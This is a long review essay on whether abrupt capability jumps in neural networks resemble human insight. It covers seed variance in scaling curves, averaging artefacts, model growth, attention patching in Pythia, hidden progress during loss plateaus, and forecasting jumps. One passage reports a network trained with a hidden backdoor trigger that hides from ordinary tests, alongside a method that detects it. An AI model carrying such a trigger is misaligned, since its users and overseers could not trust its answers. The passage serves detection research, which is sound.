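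Under either definition, insight is a change in a single thinker. Suppose a school tests one child of each age on whether pouring water into a narrower glass changes the amount, and the six-year-old gets it wrong but the seven-year-old gets it right. We can't tell whether the older child understood suddenly, learned over many months, or already knew the answer at five. Likewise, when a small model fails a task and a large model succeeds, we can't tell whether the large model learned it suddenly or gradually, or how early in training it did so.

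Despite this objection, the difference between the models is real, and a developer who trains a larger model may still get an ability that every smaller one lacked. But the difference isn't evidence that any learner had something like an insight.

### Averages that hide individual jumps

Psychologists often average many learners' scores at each stage of training. The average usually rises smoothly, but psychologists have long known that it may not describe any one learner. In 1956 the psychologist William Estes warned that infinitely many different individual curves could produce the same average.

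*One Giant Leap for Categorizers* (Smith and Ell, 2015) illustrates this with 50 simulated learners who each go from guessing to near-perfect accuracy in a single step. The step comes at block 50 of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 32 blocks. About 16% of such learners have made the step by block 18, and about 84% by block 82. The average score therefore climbs from a little under 60% to about 90% over those 64 blocks, although no learner improves gradually.

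The remedy is to align the learners at the point where each one reaches a fixed standard before averaging their results. When Smith and Ell did this with people learning to sort striped patterns by a simple rule, accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points from one block of six trials to the next. This alignment can exaggerate a jump, because the last block before a learner reaches the standard is by definition below it. Smith and Ell simulated 676 kinds of learner and found that this bias was negligible at the accuracy levels people had shown.

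They concluded that people "descend no gradient" in such tasks, since two well-known models of category learning that change a little on each trial couldn't reproduce the jump. That inference doesn't hold for gradual learning in general, because Löwe and colleagues' networks also learn in small steps and still jump, though on a different task.

Larger collections of individual learning curves also contain breaks. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 curves from an online brain-training site, each with 500 scores. A single smooth curve of diminishing gains fitted the averages almost perfectly, but a series of curves joined end to end fitted the individuals better. At the joins, scores tended to dip briefly and then rise above their old level. Donner and Hardy interpret this pattern as people changing strategy. They also cite Gallistel,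 Fairhurst and Balsam (2004), who found abrupt, step-like increases in the learning curves of individual animals.

However, some individual learning curves have no step. Justin Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, fitted curves to the responses of individual rats learning to expect food, and found that responding often began late but then increased relatively gradually.

An individual's curve can also be misleading about when learning happened. *Slow or sudden* (Moore and Kuchibhotla, 2022) describes mice that had to lick for water after one tone and hold back after another. On occasional trials with no water available, the mice told the tones apart much earlier in training than they did on ordinary trials. They had learned the rule quickly but were slow to act on it, perhaps because thirst made them lick after both tones.

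Averaging over learners can hide jumps that individual learners made, while testing one learner at each model size can show a jump that no learner made.

### Hundreds of training runs at each size

Published scaling curves usually rest on one training run per model size. To see what a single run misses, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers hundreds of times at each size, changing only the random seed. They used 250 seeds per size for a task that required counting from one number to another, training the models on sequences of up to 30 numbers and testing them on sequences of 60. For addition, they used 200 seeds per size, training the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and testing them on numbers with 40.

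At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned a method that worked on longer problems and one that had not, with few runs in between. Zhao and colleagues then drew scaling curves in the usual way, with one run per size, by connecting runs that shared a seed. On the counting task, the curve for seed 93 showed a sudden breakthrough, while the curve for seed 205 was nearly straight, even though both used the same data and training settings.

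Each point comes from a separate learner, even when the points are joined by seed. Zhao and colleagues mention in a footnote that the starting parameters a seed produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another. Seed 93's breakthrough comes from comparing an unlucky small model with a luckier, larger one.

All-or-nothing marking could still have produced the clusters, so the researchers also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a measure with no pass mark. They chose the worst token because errors are rare and averaging over the whole answer would hide them. The addition runs still formed two clusters. A continuous measure can sometimes split one cluster into two if it is steep enough in the middle, but the clusters also appeared when the researchers used the worst token's probability instead of its loss. On the counting task, the failed runs were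 more spread out and the split was less clear.

There was also a real threshold in model size. No addition model could handle the longer numbers with fewer than three layers when the researchers varied depth, or with fewer than two attention heads per layer when they varied width. At the threshold, successful runs appeared abruptly and were already well separated from the failures. In the counting task, one-layer models of any width never learned to count beyond the lengths they were trained on, although they were nearly perfect on shorter sequences. Zhao and colleagues call this threshold the minimum capacity for the task. It is well below the size at which most runs succeed, so someone with only one run per size would probably overestimate it.

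Above the threshold, the share of successful runs and their average score both rose gradually with model size. But the most common result jumped from failure to success.

### How steady odds produce a leap

A simple example shows how this works. Suppose that a successful run scores 0.9 and a failed run 0.05, whatever the size of the model, and that only the chance of success changes. If that chance is p, the average score over many runs is

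0.9p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.85p

| Model size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | A typical single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.135 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.305 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.05 or 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.645 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.815 | 0.9 |

The average score rises by 0.17 with each step up in model size. A researcher who trains one model per size never sees those averages, because each run scores either 0.05 or 0.9. There is a 57% chance that the runs show a single jump, with failures at the smaller sizes and successes at all the larger ones. There is a 41% chance that the score falls at least once as size increases, and a 2% chance that all five runs succeed or all five fail.

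A few extra runs don't help much. At size 3, an average over ten runs would typically differ from the true value by about 0.13, nearly as much as the difference between neighbouring sizes. With 200 runs, the typical error is 0.03.

The chance of success can fall as models get larger. On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the models got wider. Successful runs kept improving, so the dip came entirely from a temporary fall in the share of runs that succeeded. Someone who trained only one model per size might have reported that larger models lose the ability to count.

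Zhao and colleagues also tested models on forming English questions. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a model has to move "does" to the front. A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Nearly all the three-layer models scored around 70%, because they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned to move the first auxiliary. With only one run at each depth, the same experiment could show accuracy either rising to 100% or falling to 0%.

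### The test with Qwen models

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with already trained Qwen2.5 models. They replaced the parameters of the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU exam questions. With the 0.5-billion-parameter version, they did this 80 times for each mixture.

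When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero. At 10%, the runs split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at 25% or above. Above a 20% share, every run scored around the guessing level or better. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the exam questions (p < 0.001), but the loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster. Runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter version did not split at 10%. They all scored around the guessing level or better, although the paper gives the number of those runs as 80 in one place and 20 in another.

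The number of runs makes this look like stronger evidence about large models than it is. A score near zero on a four-option test is far worse than guessing, which means the model wasn't giving a valid option. The two clusters therefore mostly separate runs that had relearned the test's format from runs that hadn't. The models could also do the test before the researchers damaged them, and all the runs inherited most of their parameters from the same original model.

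Random seeds may explain some of the 2022 evidence, but it is unclear how much. MMLU scores rose above guessing in the same range of sizes in three separate model families, which luck alone is unlikely to explain. However, that range is wide enough that a model's chance of beating guessing could have risen from near zero to near certainty within it, and with only one model per size, nobody can tell how gradually it rose.

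### When larger models get there sooner

Defenders of the comparison with insight can reply that a jump across model sizes reflects sudden changes in individual learners. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger Pythia models tend to acquire an ability earlier in training. If every model goes through the same sudden change, but larger ones go through it earlier, only the larger ones may have the ability when training ends.

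For example, suppose each of four models is twice the size of the one before, and each doubling halves the number of training steps needed for the change. If the smallest model changes after 400,000 steps, the others change after 200,000, 100,000 and 50,000. If training stops at 150,000 steps, the two smaller models fail and the two larger ones succeed. If it stops at 300,000, only the smallest fails. So if the reply is right, longer training will shift the jump towards smaller models.

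Du and colleagues report results that fit this prediction. They trained 28 models of up to 6 billion parameters on at most 500 billion tokens, and all of them scored close to chance on MMLU. The models they trained for longer, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, rose above chance at a loss of about 2.2. The researchers also point out that Meta's LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, could beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because it had trained on more text that was also better filtered. When models train on the same amount of text, larger ones reach a lower loss, so a threshold in loss looks like a threshold in size.

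However, scores in Du and colleagues' experiments climbed gradually once the loss fell below the threshold. A gradual improvement that starts earlier in larger models can also look like a jump when researchers compare only finished models. To support the comparison with insight, they would need saved checkpoints from models of every size. The checkpoints would have to show an abrupt change within individual runs, and the timing of that change would have to be consistent with which finished models have the ability.

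The reply also doesn't apply to models that never make the change. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the failed runs had already stopped improving on the training problems, so they probably wouldn't have made the change later, although grokking is a reason for some doubt. Extra training would be even less likely to help the one-layer models, which failed with every seed.

Where this reply holds, the change that might count as an insight happens during each model's own training. The graph across model sizes then shows which models had changed before their training ended, and researchers need to follow one training run at a time to study the change itself.

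### Treating a family of models as one learner

Another reply is that a series of models might itself be the learner. A child's brain grows while the child learns, and we still consider it the same child who later solves the problem. If a small model could grow into a large one, results at different sizes might belong to the history of a single learner.

Some models do grow during training. OpenAI Five trained for ten months to play the video game Dota 2 while the game kept changing. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), its developers performed more than twenty operations that they called surgery. Each converted the old network into a new one that played equally well, even if its layers had a different size, and training continued from there. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a much larger case, a language model with 560 billion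 parameters that started from a trained model at half the scale.

Developers can enlarge a network without changing what it does. One method, Net2Net, splits a unit in two, as *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) explains. If the next layer multiplied the unit's output by 6, it can multiply each copy's output by 3, and the total stays the same.

Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, used a different method to enlarge a language model from 253 million to 857 million parameters by adding 36 layers to the original 12. Each new layer takes the representation x from the layer before and passes on

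x + α × B(x)

where B(x) is the layer's own computation and α is an adjustable number that starts at zero. While α is zero, the layer passes x on unchanged. Lok compared the outputs of the two models on text they had not trained on and found no difference at all. The extra 604 million parameters had no effect on behaviour until training began to change the values of α.

When enlarging a learner preserves the function it computes, the increase in size can't itself be the moment of insight. Any new ability has to come from the training that follows. If the ability appeared suddenly, it would be a jump over training time in a recently enlarged learner.

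Inheriting parameters doesn't guarantee that a model keeps what it learned. Lok trained the enlarged model on books and then on computer code, and tested it again on the encyclopedia articles that the original had learned from. The typical probability it gave to the right token fell from about one in 28 to one in 481. Growth had allowed the model's outputs to vary in 36 new directions, and all of them were still available, so the model hadn't forgotten for lack of capacity. To count as one learner in a useful sense, a lineage of models would have to carry over the abilities and partial solutions that bear on the problem, in its parameters or some other memory.

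A shared name or developer is a much weaker link. Anthropic's engineers surely learned from earlier models before they built Claude Mythos Preview, but that knowledge was in their own heads and notes. A new model can also train on text that an older one wrote, much as a student learns from a teacher. If the student then solves a problem the teacher couldn't, it doesn't follow that either had a sudden insight.

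To test the lineage reply, researchers could train a small model until it stopped improving on some task, then copy it and enlarge the copy without changing its outputs. They would then train both models on the same text and test them at short intervals. If the enlarged model suddenly succeeded while the original did not improve, a single learner would have made the jump with help from the extra size. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with many random seeds, since one lucky run could produce the same result.

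## Whether an internal change causes the change in behaviour

A jump in a model's test scores doesn't reveal whether the model has reorganised internally. Scores can change abruptly or smoothly, and the organisation behind them can change or stay much the same, which gives four combinations:

| | Organisation changes | Organisation stays much the same |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changes abruptly | Pythia models learning to copy a list | A pass mark applied to gradual improvement |
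| Behaviour changes smoothly | A small model laying the groundwork for induction heads | A model getting better at keeping track of objects |

Induction heads and BERT's grammar belong in the same group as copying in Pythia.

A pass/fail threshold can make a model's score jump even if nothing inside the model has reorganised. To show that this happened in a real case, researchers would have to find the same mechanism at work before and after the jump. The studies of misleading measures looked only at outputs, so they could not show this.

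Better scores without much internal reorganisation are easier to document. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave language models descriptions of what seven boxes contained, such as "The apple is in Box F", and tested whether they could name the contents of one box. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Two versions trained further on arithmetic scored 82%.

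Prakash and colleagues traced the original model's ability to 72 attention heads, which find the answer by tracking its position in the text. When they disabled all but these heads in the arithmetic-trained models, the models still scored 72% or 73%, nearly nine-tenths of their score with every head active. The rest of the score depended on additional heads, so the organisation had changed a little, but most of the mechanism was doing the same job better. The researchers compared finished models, so the improvement could have been smooth or abrupt.

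### Putting later attention maps into an earlier model

Baherwani and colleagues studied training checkpoints of Pythia to find out what changes inside a model when its behaviour jumps. They counted an ability as present once the correct token became the model's most probable next token. For the repeated list, this happened at widely different points in training across runs, and in some runs of the smaller models it never happened. For each run they studied, they compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one before it, usually 1,000 steps earlier.

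An attention head's attention map consists of the weights it gives to earlier tokens across a whole prompt. Baherwani and colleagues recorded one head's map while running the later checkpoint on a prompt. They then ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt with that map in place of the head's own, a kind of substitution called patching. Everything else came from the earlier checkpoint, including the parameters that determine what information the head passes on.

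They did this for each head in turn and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. They excluded heads that had only started to attend more to the first token in the text, since this pattern is common and gives little information about the task. Then they patched in the maps of up to 16 of the most influential heads together. This recovered most of the ability without further training of the earlier checkpoint. Patching more heads had a larger effect, and no single head accounted for the jump.

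In the repeated-list task, two of these heads had changed from nearly uniform attention to recognisable patterns. One now attended to the previous token and the other to the token that the model had to copy, and the task required both.

The researchers found similar results on three other tasks:

- completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text
- continuing a numbered list
- choosing the right name in a sentence like the one about Anna and Tom.

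In the name task, one head at first put considerable weight on the wrong name, John, at the point where the model had to answer. After the jump, it put most of its weight on the correct name, Mary.

### A puzzle learned one row at a time

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also invented tasks for which they knew it. In the linear-map task, a small transformer is given 16 random bits (zeros and ones) and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on three of the input bits. For example, the fifth output bit might be 1 whenever an odd number of input bits 2, 9 and 14 are 1. The rules form a table with one row for each output bit, and the table stays the same throughout training.

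The best prediction from a partly correct row is still a guess, because when only two of the three relevant bits are known, the third is equally likely to make the total odd or even.

The overall loss had long plateaus that ended in sharp drops. The researchers plotted the loss for each output bit separately and found that each drop came from learning one row of the table. Guessing a bit gives a loss of 0.69, so learning one row lowers the average over the 16 output bits by about 0.04. In one case, two heads had nearly uniform attention at step 2,500, but by step 3,000 they were together attending to the right input bits for a single row. Networks with different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times.

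The researchers then raised the attention scores of the correct input bits throughout training, and the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. When each output depended on eight bits instead of three, an ordinary network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but one with the extra attention learned the task in fewer than 1,000. The hard part was therefore finding which bits to use, while working out whether their total was odd or even was easy. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight.

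In a second task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The plateau was longer for longer rows, although the rule was no more complicated. With 512 cells per row, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers directed its attention to the right cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

These networks solved the linear-map task by finding 16 separate patterns, each useful without the others, rather than through one reorganisation. This is more like discovering 16 facts about a puzzle than suddenly seeing how the whole puzzle works.

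### What the patching shows

In the patching experiment, the researchers changed only the attention maps and most of the ability appeared, which is stronger evidence of causation than a coincidence in timing. Just before the jump, the rest of the network could already use the right attention pattern. This supports the view that an internal change causes the jump, but a much narrower change than a reorganisation of the whole model. It also fits the argument that a jump happens when the model acquires the last missing part.

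Patching may make the earlier model look closer to success than it was. In the repeated-list task, the copying head's map points directly to the token that the model should produce. If the earlier model succeeds once the map is inserted, it can copy a token that has been located for it, but it may have been far from able to locate that token without help.

The result must also be reconciled with Singh and colleagues' finding that supplying attention to the previous token from the start of training barely changed the plateau and jump. The two experiments intervened at different times. Singh and colleagues' network still had to learn matching and copying, while the Pythia models may have learned to copy long before the jump. The part missing just before a jump may not be the one that delayed learning for most of the plateau.

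Performance jumped at different times on different prompts for the same task, which is another reason to think the change is narrow. In the 410-million-parameter models, Baherwani and colleagues found that pairs of copying prompts shared, on average, about six of their 16 most influential heads, compared with the one or two expected by chance. In one run, they shared only two. The researchers speculate that a model may learn a general method all at once but learn at different times when to apply it. A person who grasped a general rule for copying lists would probably use it on all of them.

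The patching experiment doesn't explain why the attention maps changed when they did. A map depends on the head's own parameters and on the representations it receives from earlier layers, and either could have changed first. The Pythia results are also limited to fairly elementary abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters. In the invented tasks, the right attention pattern depends on fixed positions. Baherwani and colleagues caution that patterns that depend on content, such as those of induction heads, may behave differently.

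### Stages under a smooth loss

A network's internal organisation can also change while its behaviour barely changes. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) describes a small network learning addition modulo 31. The network's internal features kept changing while its training loss was almost flat.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for hidden stages in a language model with about 3 million parameters. They used the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely a model's parameters must be set to keep the loss low.

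Suppose a network has one parameter, w, and its loss is w². The loss is below a small number ε for a range of w that is 2√ε wide. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the range is 2ε^(1/4) wide. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the range 100-fold in the first network but only tenfold in the second. With many parameters, the range becomes a volume, and apart from a logarithmic factor,

volume of low-loss settings ≈ c × ε^λ

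where c is a constant and λ (lambda) is the local learning coefficient. It is ½ for w² and ¼ for w⁴. A low coefficient means that the parameters can change in many ways with little effect on the loss. Parameters with no effect at all add nothing to λ, so it also serves as a measure of the model's complexity.

The researchers estimated λ at each checkpoint by letting the parameters wander at random near their current values and measuring how much the loss rose. Strictly, the coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a model in training hasn't reached, but the estimates were stable. Hoogland and colleagues divided the training run at the points where λ briefly stopped changing, then looked for what the model had learned in each stage:

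| Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predicting the next token from the current one alone |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and use of position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads, with better in-context learning |

They found no significant changes in a fifth stage after that. Other runs with different seeds divided into similar stages.

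The heads that would later work together to copy began to connect between steps 900 and 6,500, when the earlier head started writing to a part of the internal representation that the later head reads. This happened before the researchers could measure any related change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. This early connection would help explain why patching works in Pythia, since later attention maps are useful only if the rest of the mechanism already exists.

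The paper's title claims more than its evidence shows. Changes in λ coincided with changes in structure and behaviour, but the researchers did not alter λ to test its effect, and they leave the question of causation to future work. They also can't fully explain why λ fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500. The fall suggests that the model was getting simpler while new heads were forming.

### Separating a loss into directions

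Hoogland and colleagues checked each stage against skills they already knew about. Kangaslahti and colleagues developed a method that doesn't require choosing a skill in advance. It splits the change in loss by token and by the direction in which the parameters moved. For a small step in training,

change in a token's loss ≈ sum over directions of (slope in that direction × distance moved)

with a correction for curvature. If movement in one direction lowers a token's loss by 0.3 and movement in another raises it by 0.3, the token's loss stays flat although both changes are large. The researchers then grouped tokens whose losses changed in a similar way along the same direction.

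They tried the method on a 9-million-parameter transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the groups matched positions in the answer, such as hundreds or tens, but did not pick out sums that require carrying a 1. Carries made up at most 51% of any group. After they separated the directions, carries made up 97% of one group. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, groups corresponded to grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

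By their measure, Kangaslahti and colleagues found that 35.5% of the groups in the addition model had a hidden breakthrough after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off. They found none when they used the ordinary loss curves. But the measure dates a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The percentage therefore shows that different skills were still changing late in training, while the evidence that they changed suddenly comes from the shapes of the curves. The 97% figure also comes from the best of many groups.

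The method finds a direction linked to carrying, but it doesn't show how the model carries. Nobody tested whether blocking movement in that direction would stop the model from learning to carry.

### Changes that ordinary tests miss

Tests may miss an abrupt change in behaviour, or any change, if they leave out the inputs on which it occurs. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a small transformer to infer a numerical rule from examples. Late in training, it continued to improve on typical examples but got worse at handling unusually large numbers. Over the same period, many of the parameters in its final layers shrank to zero.

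*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a network was trained with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it give a particular wrong answer. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while the network's accuracy on ordinary test inputs remained at 81%. The paper's method can detect such changes because it compares networks by their parameters instead of their answers to a fixed set of inputs. On grokking, the method showed that the network's organisation kept changing after the visible jump and settled only near the end of training.

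### Models and brain scans

*Triple Phase Transitions* (Nakagi, Tada and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal activity of larger models, with about 7 billion parameters, to human brain activity. Six people had watched 8.3 hours of films and television drama in a brain scanner. The researchers gave the models written descriptions of the scenes at different points in training and tested how well the models' activity predicted the brain recordings.

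Three models showed a similar sequence:

1. After roughly 1 to 10 billion tokens of training, the match with the brain and scores on question-answering tests both rose quickly.
2. Until about 300 billion tokens, the match got worse and the test scores stagnated.
3. After that, test scores rose again and the match improved slightly.

The models' internal activity was similar within each phase but changed considerably between phases.

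This evidence is weaker than patching because it is only correlational. The match with the brain closely followed a measure of how many dimensions the model's activity occupied, at least in the first two phases, so the similarity may not be specific to how people think. The changes may also be less sudden than they appear, since the third phase in one model lasted from about 300 billion to 3.9 trillion tokens, more than nine-tenths of training. Nakagi and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't fully explain the mechanisms.

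The comparison also can't show whether a jump in a model resembles what happens in the brain when someone suddenly finds a solution, because the people in the scanner were following a story rather than solving a problem.

### Tests for restructuring

Researchers should call a jump "restructuring" only if they can describe how the model did the task before and after the jump, and the two methods differ. A higher score isn't enough if the same attention heads still perform the same function, which rules out most of the improvement in Prakash and colleagues' arithmetic-trained models. Induction heads meet this standard because their copying rule replaces predictions based on word frequencies.

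A mechanism that forms after an ability appears can't have produced it, but one that forms earlier may have. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and Lee (2024) studied generative models trained on simple artificial data. They found that they could get the models to manipulate a concept by intervening on their internal activity before they could do so with ordinary prompts. The internal change was sudden. The scattered timing in Pythia allows a stricter test with many seeds. If a mechanism produces an ability, runs that form the mechanism early should generally gain the ability early too.

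Researchers then need to intervene, ideally by both supplying the mechanism and blocking it. Supplying it should produce the ability, as patching did in Pythia, and blocking it should prevent or delay the ability, as the penalty on grammatical attention did in BERT. Barez and colleagues describe a useful design called a forked run, in which researchers start two copies of a model from the same checkpoint and change one thing in one of them. To test for restructuring, they could fork the run shortly before the expected jump and block the mechanism in one copy.

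An experiment that blocks one component also needs to block any others that can take over its role. In one of Singh and colleagues' networks, the strongest induction head could do the task alone with 98% accuracy, but the network also scored about 98% without it because weaker heads took over. An intervention can also produce the right behaviour by an unintended route, as Barez and colleagues warn, so inducing an ability doesn't by itself prove that the model normally does the task in the same way.

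Finally, a new way of representing a task should transfer to new cases. Singh and colleagues tested their network on 100 kinds of handwritten character it had never seen, and separately on pairs of labels they had kept out of training. It did well on both, which is good evidence that it had learned a general rule. Transfer is less certain in Pythia because there is limited overlap between the heads used for different prompts. Researchers could test it by patching the heads identified with one prompt while the model works on others. The same test applies to people. Someone who has realised that coins can be stacked should find other stacking puzzles easier than someone who has only memorised the final arrangement of the eight coins.

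## What builds up in a network before a jump

A network's error can stay flat for most of training while its weights move steadily towards a solution. The clearest demonstration uses a puzzle where a partly correct solution scores no better than random guessing.

### Finding the bits that matter

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a task called sparse parity. The input is a random string of n bits, and the network must output whether the number of 1s among k particular bits is odd or even. The network isn't given the positions of those k bits, and for three bits out of 50 there are 19,600 possible sets.

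As in Baherwani and colleagues' linear-map task, a network that has found two of the three bits still can't beat guessing. The error therefore stays near 50% for a long time and then falls rapidly. Most of the networks saw new examples at every step, so they weren't memorising answers before the drop.

In a million runs, Barak and colleagues saw none succeed almost immediately, as some would have if the network were simply testing sets at random until it hit the right one. They also found that networks with the same starting weights finished at similar times even when they trained on different examples, so the starting weights largely determine when the jump happens.

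The first step of gradient descent already contains some information about which bits matter. Barak and colleagues show this with a single artificial neuron with equal weights on all its inputs. For 51 bits, four of which matter, their formula gives an average push of about 0.0011 on each relevant weight and 0.00007 on each irrelevant one. The push varies randomly by about 0.7 on any one example, so the difference shows up only when averaged over a very large number of examples.

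To see why this progress doesn't affect the error, they analysed a simplified network that divides the bits into k groups, with one relevant bit in each. It computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums together. If we ignore random variation between examples, only the weights on the relevant bits change, and each grows in proportion to the product of the others. If there are four groups and every weight starts at 1, then

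rate of change of w = w³

where w is the weight on each relevant bit. For groups of 100 bits, solving this equation gives:

| Share of training time | Weight on each relevant bit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 50.0% |
| 90% | 3.2 | 49.5% |
| 96% | 5 | 48.9% |
| 99% | 10 | 39% |
| 99.9% | 32 | 0.3% |

The weights grow throughout training, but the answer is reliable only when the weight on each of the four relevant bits outweighs those on the 99 irrelevant bits in its group. Barak and colleagues proved that with three or more groups, the share of training spent at 49% error or worse approaches 100% as the groups get larger.

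In ordinary networks, the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew gradually during the plateau. This measure also distinguished networks that were learning the rule from networks trained on noise. In two of the wider designs, the error fell steadily from the start, without a plateau, so whether a plateau occurs depends on the network as well as the task.

### What a transformer does while it is stuck

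Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied a task where partial success is visible. A small transformer reads 16 numbers and must copy the first, then give the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The loss itself plateaus and then drops sharply, so pass/fail scoring isn't responsible for the jump.

During the plateau, the model got the first output right and most of the others wrong. Other tasks had partial solutions too. When adding numbers of up to four digits, the model first learned the leading digit, which is 1 if the sum carries over into a fifth place and 0 otherwise. An earlier study, *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (Gopalani, Lubana and Hu, 2024), found that a model filling in missing entries in a table of numbers copied its input before it suddenly began to compute those entries.

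Within about 50 training steps, the stuck model also began repeating itself, with roughly 80% of its outputs matching the next one. Its internal representations of different output positions became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means they point in exactly the same direction). Neither pattern was present before training. Gopalani and Hu suspect that repetition is easy to learn, because a task that required only repeating the first number produced no noticeable plateau in the loss.

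Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but the share of attention on the correct inputs rose noticeably. Over the same period, the outputs became less repetitive and the internal representations less alike.

To test whether attention was limiting the model's progress, the researchers multiplied the attention on the correct inputs by a constant during training. Multiplying it by ten from the start shortened the plateau and kept the similarity below about 0.6, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened the plateau. When they supplied the fully trained attention pattern and trained only the later layers, there was no significant plateau. Supplying the trained MLP layer instead didn't remove the plateau.

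This agrees with Baherwani and colleagues' evidence that attention patterns are the bottleneck in Pythia. It need not conflict with Singh and colleagues' finding that supplying attention to the previous token hardly helped. That attention is only one part of an induction head, whereas Gopalani and Hu supplied all the attention their task needed.

Large language models go through a similar repetitive phase. In four sizes of Pythia, the similarity between representations rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. But these changes come very early in training, and Gopalani and Hu did not link them to a jump in any particular ability.

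A network can also contain a useful representation before its output layer can use it. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* tested this by fitting a new output layer to a network's internal features, using only the training examples. The new layer reached 90% accuracy on sums the network hadn't seen more than 3,000 steps before the network itself did. Training loss varied by less than 8% while the network's accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to above 90%.

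### Fine-tuning a small model to forecast a larger one

If a model is close to gaining an ability, a little extra training on the task might be enough for it to do so. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* to predict when models without the extra training would begin to do better than guessing.

They took checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model that scored at or near chance on four sets of questions, and fine-tuned them on different amounts of task data. Fine-tuned models began to improve at a higher training loss, which means at an earlier stage of general training. More task data moved that point earlier still. The researchers fitted the relationship with

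E = k × (log D)^α + C

E is the training loss at which improvement begins, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. Setting D to the small number of solved examples that normally appear in the prompt gives a prediction of E without fine-tuning.

They checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and all four were within 0.1 of the correct loss. By leaving out the later checkpoints, they also measured how far ahead the method could predict. On MMLU, they could predict the start of improvement from models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model to show it. The factor was 3.9 for the grade-school problems in GSM8K, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for common-sense questions.

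The jumps on MMLU and the common-sense questions remained when Snell and colleagues scored the probability of the correct answer, so fine-tuning revealed something on these tasks that this smoother measure did not. But they don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up a change it hasn't yet made.

### Forecasting a jump within one training run

Howe (2026) writes in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* that most proposed warning signs have never been tested as forecasts. A proper test would measure how far ahead of a jump the sign appears and how often it appears when no jump follows.

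Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The jump, when a model began to copy repeated sequences, came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. It could be anticipated from the head that attends to the previous token, which forms before the induction head. This head typically appeared 975 steps before the jump, and the runs developed it in almost the same order as they jumped (a rank correlation of 0.977).

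A threshold in the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, when the jump was already under way. The small early improvements in copying did not predict when the jump would come.

Howe then applied the forecasting rule, without changing it, to new runs. With a wider model and less repetition in the text, all ten jumps fell within the predicted 300-step window. With a different artificial language, nine out of ten did.

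The fixed delay did not hold when Howe changed the learning rate or the number of examples per step. Across 80 runs, a proportional rule worked better, with the warning coming about 84% of the way to the jump. If the warning comes at step 5,000, the jump should follow at around step 5,950.

A sign can reliably precede a jump without causing it. Howe also designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself, and trained ten models on it that could not develop induction heads. All ten still showed the warning sign. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring a slight improvement in copying. The forecast therefore depends on knowing in advance which mechanism will produce the ability. A more general signal that didn't require this knowledge looked excellent at first in Howe's grokking experiments, but failed when tested on new runs.

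Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, proposes another general signal: how much the result of training on two batches of examples changes when their order is reversed. If the loss surface is nearly flat, the order hardly matters. On two language-like tasks, this difference rose before the jump in all 26 runs in which Xu detected both the rise and the jump.

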